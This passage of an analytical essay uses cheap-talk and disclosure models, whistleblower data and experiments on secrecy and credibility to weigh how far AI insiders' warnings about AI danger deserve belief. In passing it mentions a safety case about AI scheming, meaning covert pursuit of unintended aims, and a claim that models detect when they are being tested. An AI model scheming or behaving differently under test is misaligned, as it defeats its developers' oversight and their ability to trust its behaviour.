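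Suppose she can say only "low" or "high", and that the two meanings divide at some cut, *c*. A legislator who hears "low" responds with the middle of the lower interval, *c*/2, and one who hears "high" responds with the middle of the upper one, (1 + *c*)/2. For the arrangement to be an equilibrium, meaning that neither person could do better by changing their own behaviour alone, an insider who knows that the danger is exactly *c* must not care which word she uses. She wants a response of *c* + *b*, where *b* is her bias, so that figure has to lie halfway between the two responses:

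*c* + *b* = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = 1/4 + *c*/2

*c* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the cut between "low" and "high" is at 0.3, and the legislator responds with 0.15 to "low" and 0.65 to "high". An insider who knows that the danger is 0.28 would like a response of 0.38. She would prefer to exaggerate a little, but she can only do so by saying "high", and 0.65 is further from 0.38 than 0.15 is. So she says "low", and the legislator can believe her.

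There is no room for a third message, because the condition at each cut makes every interval wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three intervals would therefore take up more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 on a scale of length 1. As the bias grows, the cut moves towards zero, and it reaches zero when the bias is 1/4. From that point the insider would say "high" whatever she knew, and the legislator would do best to ignore her.

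| Speaker's bias | Where the cuts lie | Messages the listener can believe | Reduction in the listener's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | none | 1 | 0% |

The last column compares the listener's expected loss with the loss if nobody had said anything. Talk is still quite useful when the speaker's bias is modest. At a bias of 0.2, however, "high" covers everything from 0.1 upwards, so hearing it moves the legislator's response only from 0.5 to 0.55. The likelihood ratio is close to 1 because a biased speaker would give the warning nearly as readily if the danger were small.

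The messages also differ in how far they move the legislator. With a bias of 0.1, an insider who wants more caution moves the legislator by 0.15 when she raises the alarm and by 0.35 when she says there is little to worry about. The effect is reversed for a company that wants a response 0.1 lower than the legislator does. The cut would be at 0.7, and an admission of danger would move the legislator by 0.35, further than any reassurance would. Whether AI companies want the public to worry less is disputed, and the answer matters a good deal to how a listener should interpret Amodei's partial agreement with Coxon.

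### Why an informed insider may be vague

The insider in this example knows the danger exactly, but she says only "high" because her aims differ slightly from the listener's and he couldn't rely on anything more precise. She would give the same warning whether the danger was 0.35 or 0.95. Critics who concluded from Sharma's "the world is in peril" that he must not know much were therefore too hasty.

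The model doesn't make vagueness a sign of knowledge either, since somebody who knew nothing could also say "high". It also explains only vagueness about how large a danger is. Forlini complained that Coxon offered no screenshots or emails, and a difference in aims doesn't explain their absence in the same way, because other people can check a screenshot.

Insiders sometimes give figures. Hubinger, for example, put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. If listeners suspect that he wants more caution than they do, they should hear this as "high" and put little weight on the difference between 10% and, say, 15%. This doesn't imply that he is lying, because in the model a bias can come from simply caring more about extinction, or less about cheap software, than the listener does.

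The legislator also needs to know how large the bias is. People who looked into Coxon's scholarship and his contacts with campaigners were in effect trying to estimate it. That was reasonable, but even an exact estimate would have shown them only how much precision to read into his words, not how large the danger was.

There is always another equilibrium, in which the listener ignores everything. If the legislator ignores insiders, they have no reason to choose their words carefully, and if they speak carelessly, he is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin call this babbling. They think it is absurd between people who share a language and some interests, because ordinary listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

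*Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes (Sobel, 2007), gives a formal reason to expect people to do better than babbling. Its condition is that the speaker at the bottom of the scale must not wish she could prove who she is. In the worked example, an insider who knows that the danger is zero wants a response of 0.1. If everyone babbles, the legislator picks 0.5, and she would much rather he knew the truth and picked 0. With the two messages, he picks 0.15, which she prefers to 0. Under fairly standard assumptions, only the equilibrium with the most messages meets this condition.

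The result is encouraging, but it concerns people who already understand each other's words. When an audience decides to treat all AI warnings as marketing, the outcome is close to what game theorists call babbling, where messages carry no information and listeners ignore them. Future insiders then have less reason to distinguish a serious worry from a slight one.

### Why evidence usually comes out when people can show it

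*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of communication into two groups and traces one of them to work by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981. In their models, the speaker can withhold information but can't lie about it. Documents work roughly this way. An insider can withhold a test report, but if she shows it and somebody can confirm that it is genuine, she can't lie about what it says.

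Suppose each company has tested how safe its model is, on a scale from 0 to 100, and wants to look as safe as possible. If the public assumed that a silent company was average, every company scoring above 50 would publish. Silence would then mean a score below 50, or 25 on average, so the companies between 25 and 50 would publish too. By the same reasoning, companies above 12.5 would publish next, and so on down. In the end, only a company with nothing to gain from publishing stays silent, so the public can assume the worst about it. Economists call this unravelling. The companies publish even though no law forces them to, because the public reads silence as bad news.

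An insider who wants to raise the alarm has a reason to withhold evidence that the danger is small. Listeners who reasoned this way would take a warning without documents to mean that any documents showed little cause for alarm. People who demand evidence rely on the same intuition, which would be sound if the insider were known to have evidence and to be free to show it.

A known penalty for disclosure weakens this only partly. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* pairs unravelling with a 1983 model by Verrecchia in which publishing has a cost. If breaking a confidentiality agreement hurt an insider as much as a fall of 0.1 on the danger scale in how seriously listeners take her, she would still publish any evidence that put the danger above 0.2. Listeners would then rightly take her silence to mean a danger of about 0.1. But if the penalty were 0.5 or more, nobody would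 publish, and listeners would learn nothing from silence. OpenAI's old threat to take back vested equity may well have been that large a penalty for some employees.

### How confidentiality protects people with nothing to show

Confidentiality does more damage when listeners don't know whether a speaker has anything to show. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) wanted to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price if released but wouldn't hurt the firm's future earnings. Smith's lecture also covers the model that grew out of this paper, in which some managers have no information and investors can't tell them from those who are withholding it.

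The effect is easy to calculate for insiders. Suppose half of them have evidence that they can show, and it is equally likely to point to any danger from 0 to 1. The other half have nothing they can show. Every insider wants listeners to think the danger as high as possible. Those with strong evidence show it, and those whose evidence falls below some level, *x*, keep it to themselves. An insider exactly at *x* gains nothing either way, so *x* must equal the average danger among everyone who shows nothing:

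*x* = [½ × ½ + ½*x* × *x*/2] ÷ [½ + ½*x*]

This simplifies to *x*² + 2*x* − 1 = 0, which gives *x* = 0.41. A listener who sees no evidence should therefore put the danger at 0.41, only slightly below their initial estimate of 0.5. An insider whose documents point to a danger of 0.2 does better to withhold them and let people think she can't share them. If 90% of insiders could show evidence, silence would lower the listener's estimate to 0.24. If only 10% could, the estimate would be 0.49.

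Dye's silent managers knew nothing, but some silent insiders know a great deal and have signed confidentiality agreements. A listener should draw the same conclusion from their silence as from the managers', as long as the agreements cover strong and weak evidence alike. Farrell and Rabin describe a similar case, in which Sally wants to keep her knowledge to herself whatever it is, so her refusal to talk reveals nothing about it. But some reasons for secrecy apply mainly to strong evidence. For example, a recipe for a cyberattack only needs to be hidden if the attack works. If an insider could show that she was silent for that kind of reason, her silence would itself be somewhat alarming.

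Anyone can say "I have seen things I can't share", whether or not it is true. If insiders were free to publish, a listener could ask for the evidence, and a bluffer would have none to show. Under a confidentiality agreement, the bluffer and the honest insider give the same answer, so the listener trusts the bluffer more, and the honest insider less, than each deserves. Sharma did slightly better by naming his two documents, since a bluffer would have been taking a risk by inventing them.

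Companies can hide information in the same way. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, explains why managers disclose selectively when some of their information is commercially sensitive. A company can withhold an embarrassing test result by citing trade secrets or dangerous details, and outsiders can't easily object because they know it has both.

The timing of a disclosure occasionally reveals that a company had been withholding information. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988), investors sometimes learn bad news on their own, and managers then release information showing that things are less bad than people feared. Those managers must have had the information earlier. Similarly, if a company answered a public break-in by its models with an old and fairly reassuring test report, people would learn that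 it had withheld the report. They would also learn that the company had not thought the report good enough to publish until people feared something worse.

### When one laboratory warns another

Competitors have a particular reason to distrust a company's warnings. Farrell and Rabin consider two firms that would both profit from producing less, one of which proposes, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The proposal isn't self-signalling, because the firm would want its rival to cut output even if it planned to cheat. A laboratory that says "this is dangerous, so let us all slow down" is in the same position. Farrell and Rabin suspect that such talk often works anyway, and they note that antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices, presumably because those discussions can work.

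*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper, describes a model with two competing laboratories. Each has an early warning system, such as a set of tests for dangerous behaviour, whose results the other can't see. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to disclose its warning evidence to the other. Even evidence of imminent danger may not be enough to make them act together, because the laboratory that receives it may suspect the sender of exaggerating the risk to slow a competitor down.

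The paper calls its first result a hysteresis trap (hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed). Each laboratory sets too high a risk threshold for acting because it fears losing its place in the race. Even a compelling warning then fails to prompt coordinated safety work. A rival laboratory might fully believe the warning and still not respond, so a lack of response is poor evidence that the warning was weak.

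The second result is that a laboratory that discloses selectively, to make a warning look more severe, can undermine trust in the evidence that it and a rival share. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmless model has a 5% chance of producing an alarming result in any one test. If the laboratory ran a single test and shared it, an alarming result is some evidence of danger. If it ran 20 and shared the worst, a harmless model would produce at least one alarming result about 64% of the time. A rival who sees only the one result can't tell which of these happened, even though the result is genuine. Readers face the same problem when an insider publishes one frightening transcript without mentioning how many ordinary ones there were.

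According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself. A rival with a model nearly as capable could soon run the test and catch an exaggeration, so the sender has less to gain from exaggerating. This is rather awkward as practical advice, because the competitor best able to check a warning is usually the one closest behind, which the sender would most like to slow down. That competitor is also likely to find the danger soon without help.

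How far these results apply to real companies depends on what the costly project would achieve and how much a laboratory loses by falling behind, and nobody has measured either well. The paper also assesses whether laboratories could game existing early warning systems, and it offers a simplified procedure for scoring a warning. The procedure is based on a published safety case about scheming, which is an AI system's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend.

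A member of the public cannot verify such evidence, but it can still help them to ask who can. Researchers at several companies can check Coxon's remark about models detecting tests, but nobody can check his forecast of extinction.

### What the models leave out

The speakers in these models will say anything that serves their purpose, but real people are more honest. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that people seem to lie less, and question each other less, than they should according to game theory. They cite a 1995 bargaining experiment in which people who could talk freely got more out of their deals than is theoretically possible for self-interested bargainers with private information. They take this to suggest that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. Insiders who resign over ethics may well be among those people.

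Lying can also bring penalties. An insider who invents a fact about a former employer risks a lawsuit and the contempt of colleagues who know better, and one who expects to speak again has a reputation to protect. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds to the Crawford and Sobel model a second channel in which misreporting is penalized. As that penalty becomes small, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. So it matters how large the penalty is and which statements it covers. Coxon would have faced a heavy penalty for a false claim about a particular test, but it is hard to see how anyone could penalize him for a forecast about 2030.

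The models also treat the gap between the speaker's aims and the listener's as the same however severe the danger is. That seems wrong if the danger is that everyone dies, since a legislator and an insider would both want to prevent it. Their aims might differ on moderate risks but align on extreme ones, which would make claims about extreme risks more informative. But this requires the insider to know which kind of risk she is facing, and people who disagree about the probability of extinction will still disagree about how strongly to respond.

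Economists have begun to model rival companies' shared interest in survival. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that, once their AI capabilities outrun the available safety measures, run a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has two equally advanced firms pausing together permanently. If the hazard is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and restraint becomes one. Under restraint, the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe, then waits until either safety or its rival catches up. A warning that convinced both firms that the hazard was high could therefore change what they do without a treaty.

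*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It predicts that even a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes everybody take the danger more seriously, would do little to slow the race unless it changed what the players stood to gain or lose, for example by prompting regulators to impose liability. The winner takes nearly everything in that model, so the pressure to deploy first remains. If the model is right, a resignation letter would hardly slow the race either.

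The two papers disagree mainly because they assume different prizes and different hazards. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg, 2026) adds trust, defined as a firm's belief that its rival is rational. Each firm would prefer to slow down if its rivals did the same, but when trust is low, every equilibrium is still certain to end in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster, and at high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because at intermediate trust a firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and watch, which can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early.

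The fact that a company keeps building AI is only weak evidence that its employees don't mean their warnings, although people often cite it as a reason to doubt them. Fudenberg's low-trust firms would rather slow down but race anyway, and Coxon describes Anthropic's staff in much the same way.

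## Does a grievance or a financial interest make a warning false?

People who doubt that insiders mean their warnings usually have another explanation for them. They may think the insider is bitter about a former employer, is helping to sell its products, belongs to a movement that always expected catastrophe, or is the public face of a campaign. Coxon faced most of these charges within days of resigning. Each charge has a better version that is harder to dismiss than the crude one.

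### What the critics allege

The stronger objection to a warning from someone with a grievance is that resentment can bias an honest person, not that the person invented a danger as revenge for a missed promotion. Work at an AI company is full of ambiguous events, such as a test that ended early or an email that nobody answered, and a person who already resents the management will tend to interpret them as signs of recklessness. That person would be sincere, so a test of sincerity would not reveal the bias. Colleagues who remember the events differently may be unable to say so, because the same confidentiality agreements bind them.

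Townhall called AI fearmongering "a genius marketing tactic" for the companies that warn about AI. A product powerful enough to end the world is presumably also capable enough to be useful to customers. People who make this charge often cite OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back its GPT-2 language model as too dangerous to release. But a company could benefit from such warnings without scripting them, by hiring people who sincerely believe that its technology will transform or destroy the world and leaving them free to say so. This would also explain why Hubinger and Marks could agree with Coxon in public and keep their jobs.

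The charge of ideology is that many people went to work on AI because they already thought it might kill everyone. If Coxon was one of them, his warning may reflect what he read as a student rather than anything he saw at work. Townhall reports that his 2022 scholarship came from a "Long-Term Future" programme, which suggests he was interested in such questions early on.

An advocacy campaign can promote a false warning without telling anyone what to say. The leading AI companies employ thousands of people. If one employee in a thousand would sincerely raise a false alarm in a given year, a campaign could find several of them and make the most articulate one famous, while the public heard nothing from their colleagues.

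Townhall makes the marketing and campaigning charges in the same article, but they are hard to reconcile. The campaigners it describes want strict regulation, and it notes that some politicians want to ban advanced AI outright, an odd thing for an AI company to encourage as advertising. Large companies might plausibly support some rules because their smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. But Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would probably hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more than anyone. Marketing explains a company's own announcements much better than it explains a resignation that accuses the company of gambling with people's lives.

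### When a motive counts against a warning

An engineer who has found a real danger may also hate her boss. Her motive counts against her warning only to the extent that it would have led her to give the same warning if there had been no danger.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real and, independently, a 30% chance that an insider has a grievance. If the danger is real, an insider with a grievance warns with probability 80%, and one without a grievance with probability 60%. If there is no danger, the figures are 50% and 2%. (All of these numbers are invented.) In 1,000 such situations, the warnings would divide like this:

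| | Situations | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Danger, grievance | 30 | 24 |
| Danger, no grievance | 70 | 42 |
| No danger, grievance | 270 | 135 |
| No danger, no grievance | 630 | about 13 |

Of the roughly 214 warnings, 66 are true, so a listener should put the probability that the danger is real at about 31%. If the listener learns that the speaker has a grievance, only the first and third rows apply. In those rows, 24 of the 159 warnings are true, so the probability falls to 15%. If the listener can rule out a grievance, the other two rows apply and the probability rises to about 77%.

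Confirming the grievance halves the probability of danger to 15%, which is still higher than the 10% the listener started with. Aggrieved insiders in this example raise many false alarms, but they are still more likely to warn when the danger is real than when it isn't. Proving that the speaker has a grudge therefore doesn't justify ignoring the warning entirely.

Hearing a warning raises the chance that the insider has a grievance from 30% to about 74%, because 159 of the 214 warnings come from aggrieved insiders. A listener should therefore already suspect a grievance, and a journalist who confirms it has told them less than it seems. Learning that the insider has no grievance is more surprising and changes the estimated chance that the warning is true much more, from 31% to 77%.

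These results depend heavily on the assumption that an aggrieved insider would raise a false alarm half the time. Some grudges may only give people the nerve to speak. If aggrieved insiders raised false alarms just 2% of the time, like everyone else, confirming the grudge would put the probability of danger at about 82%, slightly higher than ruling it out would. A reward that an agency pays only after checking a report could work the same way, since it encourages people to speak but pays nothing for false alarms the agency catches.

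The example also assumes that the grievance has nothing to do with the danger, which is often wrong. An employee who reports a serious problem and is then sidelined has a grievance because of the danger. Suppose insiders have a grievance in 60% of cases where the danger is real and 30% of cases where it isn't. After confirming the grievance, the probability of danger would then be 26% instead of 15%. So anger that began before the insider noticed any danger is a better reason for doubt than anger that began after their manager ignored a report.

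The same question applies to the other charges. A charge of marketing depends on whether the company would have wanted this particular warning if its models were harmless, and a charge of ideology depends on whether the speaker would have said the same thing whatever they had seen. An insider who joined as a sceptic and can say what changed their mind has a good answer. One who held the same opinion before joining has a weaker answer, although they may have seen things that could have reassured them but didn't.

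If the speaker would have given the warning just as readily without any danger, the listener should still put the chance of danger at 10%. That doesn't make the warning false, because the danger is as likely as it was before the warning.

### Grudges and money among known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker, records what appears to have motivated each of its whistleblowers. Beri and Baker found a moral motive in at least 26 of the 30 cases. At least ten whistleblowers had a grudge, eleven did not, and the other nine cases were unclear. Eight had a financial motive. Because whistleblowers have a reason to claim noble motives, the researchers used several accounts of each case and compared the whistleblower's incentives with those of people who had stayed silent.

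At least a third of the successful whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study seem to have had a grudge, so people with grudges can be right about something important. The study can't show whether they are wrong more often than other people, because Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers, and the whistleblower had succeeded in every case. Aggrieved people whose accusations came to nothing would rarely have made the lists.

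A financial interest does not make a warning false either. Beri and Baker thought that money might have been the sole motive in only one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who correctly reported that Bernard Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. Markopolos was an outsider who worked largely from the returns that Madoff claimed, so regulators could have checked his reasoning without trusting him. Listeners cannot do this when an AI insider withholds the evidence, so the insider's motive matters much more.

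The dataset also gives some reason to think that whistleblowing causes grudges. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% ended up going to somebody outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. By the time the public hears from a whistleblower, they may well have complained internally and been punished for it, so a grudge that a reporter finds at that stage may be a result of the original complaint.

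Few of these people could have expected a reward, since only four used a legal process that might have paid them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. In the 2024 fiscal year, it received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people. The share of tips that were true is presumably much higher than the share that earned awards, because an award also requires a successful penalty. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm as long as they seldom succeed. That is reasonable for an agency with investigators, but the public has none to sort through the warnings it hears.

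### What company hotlines find

Company hotlines provide evidence about a much larger number of reports, most of them about ordinary workplace problems. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by 4,052 organisations. NAVEX sells reporting systems, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The organisations themselves decided which reports were substantiated, meaning that an investigation found them at least partly correct.

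At the median organisation, investigators substantiated 50% of the reports from people who gave their names and 34% of the anonymous ones. A listener might conclude that people who hide their names are more likely to be settling scores or guessing.

But some of the difference probably comes from what people report. Among reports about an imminent threat to people, animals or property, only 7% were anonymous and investigators substantiated 83%. Among reports about discrimination, 40% were anonymous and investigators substantiated 32%. Named reports therefore include more of the problems that are easy to confirm. Anonymous reporters are also harder to question. At the median organisation, they returned to the system to follow up on only 31% of their reports.

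Retaliation claims are the closest thing in the data to a test of grievance, because nearly everyone who makes one has a grievance against somebody. Organisations substantiated only 16% of them, but they substantiated 45% of harassment claims, which are just as personal. The low rate for retaliation therefore doesn't prove that aggrieved people are usually wrong. Retaliation may be harder to prove, since the investigator has to establish why a manager did something. The employer also has an interest in not finding against itself.

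These figures exclude reports that investigators closed for lack of information. Coxon's forecast and Sharma's remark about pressures would almost certainly have been closed for that reason. The 34% success rate therefore applies only to anonymous reports that somebody was able to check, and it would be a mistake to use it as the probability that an uncheckable warning is true. Mills's sources for Axios also weren't anonymous in the same sense, since she could presumably ask them further questions.

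### How listeners correct for a speaker's interests

Listeners often try to work out why a speaker took a position before deciding whether to believe it. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment on this that Wood had carried out with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken. Participants read about a small town whose main company was polluting a river. The company could clean up quickly and risk financial trouble, or act gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a pro-environment speech. The researchers varied whether he had worked with industrial or environmental interests, and whether his audience consisted of company workers or of environmentalists and people who depended on tourism.

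The lawyer was more persuasive when his speech went against what people would expect from his background or audience. Participants also judged his sincerity separately from his accuracy. They thought he was insincere when he told a sympathetic audience what it wanted to hear. When his speech matched his past connections, they thought he was sincere but had a distorted view of the facts, and they still found him less persuasive.

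A warning about AI should be more credible when it comes from an AI researcher, who seems to be speaking against interest, much like an industry lawyer who defends the river. That advantage disappears if listeners decide that the researcher's loyalties lie elsewhere. Coxon's scholarship made him look more like the environmental lawyer, sincere but predictable. Someone who thinks that fear sells AI products would instead see him as telling customers what the industry wants them to hear. People who reason about interests in the same way can therefore disagree about how credible he is because they disagree about what his interests are.

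Wood also predicted that speaking against interest would stop helping when the message was very far from what the listener already believed. The listener would doubt that the facts had led the speaker to say it, and would look for some other bias. If she was right, speaking against interest would help less with a claim that AI could kill everyone than with a claim that a company skipped a test.

A source's bias affected people's judgments more when the source was more expert, in five experiments reported in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979). Participants valued hypothetical used cars with the help of estimates from sources who had examined them. The sources differed in how much they knew about cars, and each was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or neutral. In the model that predicts the effect of expertise, people first adjust the source's figure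 for bias and then give it more weight if the source is more expert. If a listener thinks that the seller's friend has added $300, correcting for this changes the final valuation by $180 when the friend's estimate gets 60% of the weight, but by only $60 when it gets 20%.

A listener who respects Hubinger's expertise has more reason to care whether he is biased than one who would ignore him anyway. The listener can adjust Hubinger's figure of more than 10% to account for bias, but it is much harder to adjust Sharma's "the world is in peril" because it doesn't include a number.

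### Secrets and details

People seem to trust information more when they are told it was secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments testing this on US foreign policy. A 2013 article, *how secrecy can distort data*, describes the first two. In the first, 97 Americans played State Department advisers and decided whether the US should support four foreign politicians, given one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each. The average rating, on a scale of one to five, was 2.53 when the researchers described the unfavourable fact as classified and 3.01 when they described the favourable fact as classified.

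In the second experiment, 56 students read two real government papers on a sale of military aircraft, one of them stamped as formerly secret. Students who thought the National Security Council's paper was the secret one rated its quality 8 out of 11, and the others rated it 6.89. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, reports a smaller difference between secret and public information in that experiment, 7.46 against 6.93. In the third experiment, according to the researchers quoted in Schneier (2013), *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, people read a 1978 memo on selling fighter jets to Taiwan, and those who thought it had been secret also considered the decisions based on it wiser.

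These people were not obviously mistaken. Dick Heuer, commenting on Richey's post, objected that a bias ought to mean a systematic error, and that nobody had shown classified reports to be less accurate than public ones. A commenter on Schneier's blog pointed out that governments keep minutes secret so that officials will speak frankly, which is a good reason to expect more candour in them. An AI company's internal memo may likewise be franker than its press release. But anyone can call a document secret, and listeners who trust the label without considering why the document was secret will be easy to fool.

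The participants could also read the documents, whereas Sharma's readers had only two titles. The experiments therefore suggest that people would give extra credence to a leaked memo, but they are weaker evidence of how people would treat someone who only says that a memo exists. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) is closer to the second case. It argues from two survey experiments that statements from unnamed officials can increase public support for military force because people infer that the policy will succeed. People might similarly assume that unnamed AI employees know something, although those employees would be criticising an institution instead of speaking for it.

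*Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* found that people generally disliked secret talks between governments but minded them less when secrecy protected sensitive information than when it helped a government avoid criticism at home. By analogy, an insider who withholds a method of attack would probably get more sympathy than a company that withholds an embarrassing test result, even if the company also had a legitimate reason.

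People who can't show their evidence are usually at a disadvantage because the detail they give affects how credible they seem. *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments* (Bell and Loftus, 1988) reports two experiments in which witnesses' relative detail affected their credibility with mock jurors. Some jurors assumed that a witness who gave more details also remembered the culprit better.

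Even trivial details can affect a verdict. In *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Bell describes a later experiment in which a defence witness said that the culprit had dropped either "a few store items" or a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi. When the prosecution's witness admitted that she couldn't remember the items, 47% of mock jurors who had heard the vague version voted to convict, compared with 6% of those who had heard the detailed one. When nobody asked her about the items, the detail had no statistically significant effect.

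An insider who has to answer "I can't discuss that" could easily sound like the witness who couldn't remember. If the company then replies with dates, test names and headcounts, it may seem better informed even when none of those details bears on the warning. Forlini's demand for screenshots was more sensible than the jurors' reasoning, because a screenshot would have been relevant and possible to check. But a listener who only wants a more vivid story is asking for something a dishonest insider can provide as easily as an honest one.

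The effect of detail is also less reliable than one would expect from the 6% and 47%. Bell reports that in four later studies, minor details had no significant effect on how honest a witness seemed. He also cites a 1981 study in which people who had correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately than those who had got the culprit wrong. Someone concentrating on the danger may likewise have forgotten who else was in the room.

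None of these experiments involved a warning about AI, and they found opposing effects. A resignation letter that mentions secret documents may seem more credible because of the secrecy but less credible because it lacks detail. Finding out which effect is larger would require a new experiment.

### When disbelief is unfair

The philosopher Miranda Fricker argues in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) that disbelieving someone can wrong them. She calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker's word less credibility than it deserves. Her best-known example is Tom Robinson, a Black man in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird* whom a white jury convicts of rape despite clear evidence that he is innocent. The jurors wrong him as a person who knows something, and they fail to learn the truth. Fricker says listeners should notice when prejudice may be affecting their judgement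 and correct for it.

Unlike Robinson, most AI insiders are highly paid, and newspapers print what they say. Fricker's central cases involve prejudices, such as those about race and sex, that affect people in many parts of their lives. She also allows for narrower cases, such as when a journal's referees are dogmatically hostile to a scientist's research method. Contempt for "doomers" might produce an injustice of that kind. Townhall reproduced a post that placed Coxon in an "EA cult", a reference to effective altruism, the movement that many people worried about AI have come from. It is fair to ask whether his beliefs would have led him to warn regardless of what he saw, but unfair to use the label to avoid asking what he saw.

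In Fricker's account, the fault lies in giving a speaker less credibility than the evidence supports, so a listener isn't required to believe anyone. In the worked example, a listener who confirms the grievance should put the danger at 15%. Going back to 10% out of contempt for the speaker would be unfair, but a listener can stay at 15%, and so think the warning is probably wrong, while treating the speaker fairly. An honest insider may find that hard to accept, but the listener has no way to know that the insider is honest, and it isn't prejudice to doubt a warning because evidence is lacking.

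## What does giving up a job or equity prove?

An honest insider who can't show evidence can still do something that most dishonest insiders would find too expensive, such as resigning from a well-paid job or giving up shares. Economists call this a costly signal, an act that is informative because someone who didn't hold the belief it expresses wouldn't think the loss worthwhile.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when such a signal can work. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, but the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *e*, and 1 to everyone else. Education makes nobody more productive in this example, but each unit costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker ½, counting effort as well as money. A less productive worker skips the education if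 2 − *e* is less than 1, and a more productive worker gets it if 2 − *e*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *e* is between 1 and 2, and the employer can then use education to identify the more productive workers.

Education can work as a signal because it is easier for better workers to get. Giving up shares costs honest and dishonest insiders the same amount of money, so it distinguishes them only if the honest ones care more about what they get in return.

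### When the price is high enough

Suppose an insider has to forfeit $1 million in shares to speak freely. Being listened to is worth $3 million to someone who is alarmed, but only $200,000 to an opportunist who isn't alarmed and likes attention.

Alarmed insider: $3 million − $1 million = a gain of $2 million

Opportunist: $200,000 − $1 million = a loss of $800,000

Only the alarmed insider accepts the loss, so a listener who sees it can conclude that the speaker believes the warning. Any loss between $200,000 and $3 million would work equally well.

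Now suppose that fame, funding for a new organisation or a better job raises the opportunist's gain to $1.5 million. The opportunist would still be $500,000 ahead after giving up the shares, so both kinds of people would give them up, and doing so would no longer tell the two apart. The shares would have to be worth more than $1.5 million to do that. Coxon's huge audience may therefore have made the next resignation slightly less convincing, because anyone considering resigning can now imagine a much larger reward.

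A larger sacrifice isn't always more informative. In Spence's example, raising *e* from 1.2 to 1.8 gives the employer no new information and only adds to the burden on the better workers. Similarly, if the opportunist stands to gain $200,000, giving up $500,000 proves sincerity as well as giving up $2 million does. A public that had come to expect $2 million would wrongly dismiss the person who gave up $500,000.

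Someone who refuses to give up a job or equity can still be sincere. If the alarmed insider thought that giving up her shares had only a one-in-four chance of making people listen, doing so would be worth $750,000 to her, and she would keep them.

The employer in Spence's model sees how its workers perform, so it eventually corrects any mistaken belief about what education shows. The public, however, seldom finds out which resigning employees were sincere, so it can go on overrating or underrating resignations for years.

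### How much sincerity is worth

In Spence's example, an employer can learn how productive a worker is from the worker's education. Giving up a job or equity shows only what the speaker believes, whereas someone who hears the warning wants to know about the danger itself.

Suppose honest insiders become alarmed 50% of the time when a danger is real and 20% of the time when it is not. Even if a listener is certain that an alarmed insider is honest, the alarm is only 2.5 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. A listener who had put the probability of danger at 10% should raise it to about 22%.

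Proof of honesty is still useful. If half of all insiders were opportunists who gave warnings 40% of the time whether or not there was a danger, a warning without that proof would be only 1.5 times as likely when there was a danger as when there wasn't. It would raise the listener's estimate to only 14%, while a sacrifice that ruled out opportunism would raise it to 22%. But once the listener is sure the speaker is honest, giving up another $10 million doesn't make the warning stronger evidence of danger.

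To raise the estimate above 22%, the listener needs to know more about how well honest insiders judge danger. If those insiders became alarmed only 5% of the time when there was no danger, the ratio would be 10 and the estimate would rise to about 53%.

A larger sacrifice might also be evidence of accuracy if the only insiders alarmed enough to give up $1 million were those who had seen the strongest evidence. But people who are certain about everything may also be more willing to give up that much. I don't know of any data showing which effect is larger among AI researchers, so a listener shouldn't assume that the person who gave up the most knew the most.

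### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024. He later wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, describes what happened next.

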